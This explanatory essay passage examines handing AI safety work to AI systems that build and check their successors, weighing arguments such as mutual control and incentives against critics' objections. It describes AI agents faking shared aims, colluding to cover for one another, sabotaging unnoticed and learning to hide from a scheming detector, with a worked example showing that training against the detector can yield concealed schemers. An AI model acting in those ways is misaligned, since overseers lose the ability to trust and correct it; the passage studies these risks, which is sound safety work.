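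Dividing tasks until somebody can verify each part is hard. A programmer can often test the parts of a program separately, but a research project made up of sound experiments can still reach a bad conclusion because its parts rest on the same mistake. The framework is a design, and its value would depend on how well agents followed it.

### When AI systems make their own successors

Some safety researchers want to hand over the job of making AI safe to AI systems, which would then build and check more capable successors. People might still sign the approvals, but they would understand too little of the work to notice a serious mistake. Supporters argue that this would be safer than leaving people in charge if two conditions hold:

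1. The AI system is at least as good as human experts at the safety work they hand over.
2. Developers have good reason to trust it to do that work at least as safely as those experts would.

The second condition is harder to establish. Supporters offer four arguments for it, which developers could combine:

- **Alignment.** The system isn't pretending to share its developers' aims, and it will keep those aims until the work is finished.
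- **Mutual control.** The AI agents watch one another closely enough that none could do serious harm unnoticed, even if some wanted to.
- **Little left to learn.** Under human supervision, AI agents have already studied the question of handing over so thoroughly that more human research would hardly change the answer.
- **Incentives.** The agents gain more by behaving well than by misbehaving, and their goals differ enough that they have little reason to cover for one another.

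Each argument needs its own evidence. Mutual control fails if all the agents overlook the same sabotage. The third argument relies on people reading random parts of the agents' research records, so they can miss problems in the parts they don't read. It works best if the agents write every step so that a reader can judge it on its own. Incentives fail if an agent expects to become powerful enough to escape the consequences.

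Critics object that the plan doesn't explain how it gets started. If people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, they can't reward a model for producing good ones. Training will reward whatever convinces them, including arguments that exploit their mistakes. Adding more models to the chain doesn't help if the first one learned to please its judges, because it will then train and approve the second.

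Supporters reply that people don't have to know the right conclusions. They can train a model to reason and revise its views as careful experts do, and then give it far more time than any expert has. Supporters also propose working in small steps, so that a model that can do three months of an expert's work helps to build one that can do six months of it, and so on. Because each new task is only slightly harder than the last, a sudden change in behaviour would be unlikely unless the model had been faking.

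The small steps make each judgement easier, but they don't resolve the objection about the first model. A model that behaves well on three-month tasks may also have poor judgement about a successor. Supporters accept that somebody must rule out faking before the first handover, and some regard this as the main problem left for people to solve.

It isn't clear what developers should do if they catch a model scheming, but discarding it and training a new one by a different method is better than training it until a detector stops flagging it. That training may only teach the model to hide. Suppose half of all new models scheme, and a detector catches 80% of the schemers and never flags an honest model. Of 100 new models, 50 honest ones and ten schemers would pass. If developers discarded the other 40, one in six of the remaining models would be a schemer. If they instead trained those 40 until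 they passed, and this only taught them to hide, half of the models in use would be schemers.

Discarding models doesn't make the figure worse than one in six as long as each new attempt is independent of the detector's earlier results. In practice, developers would learn which training methods set off fewer alarms and would keep using them. Some of those methods would produce fewer schemers, while others would produce schemers that the detector can't catch, and developers couldn't tell from the number of alarms which kind they had found.
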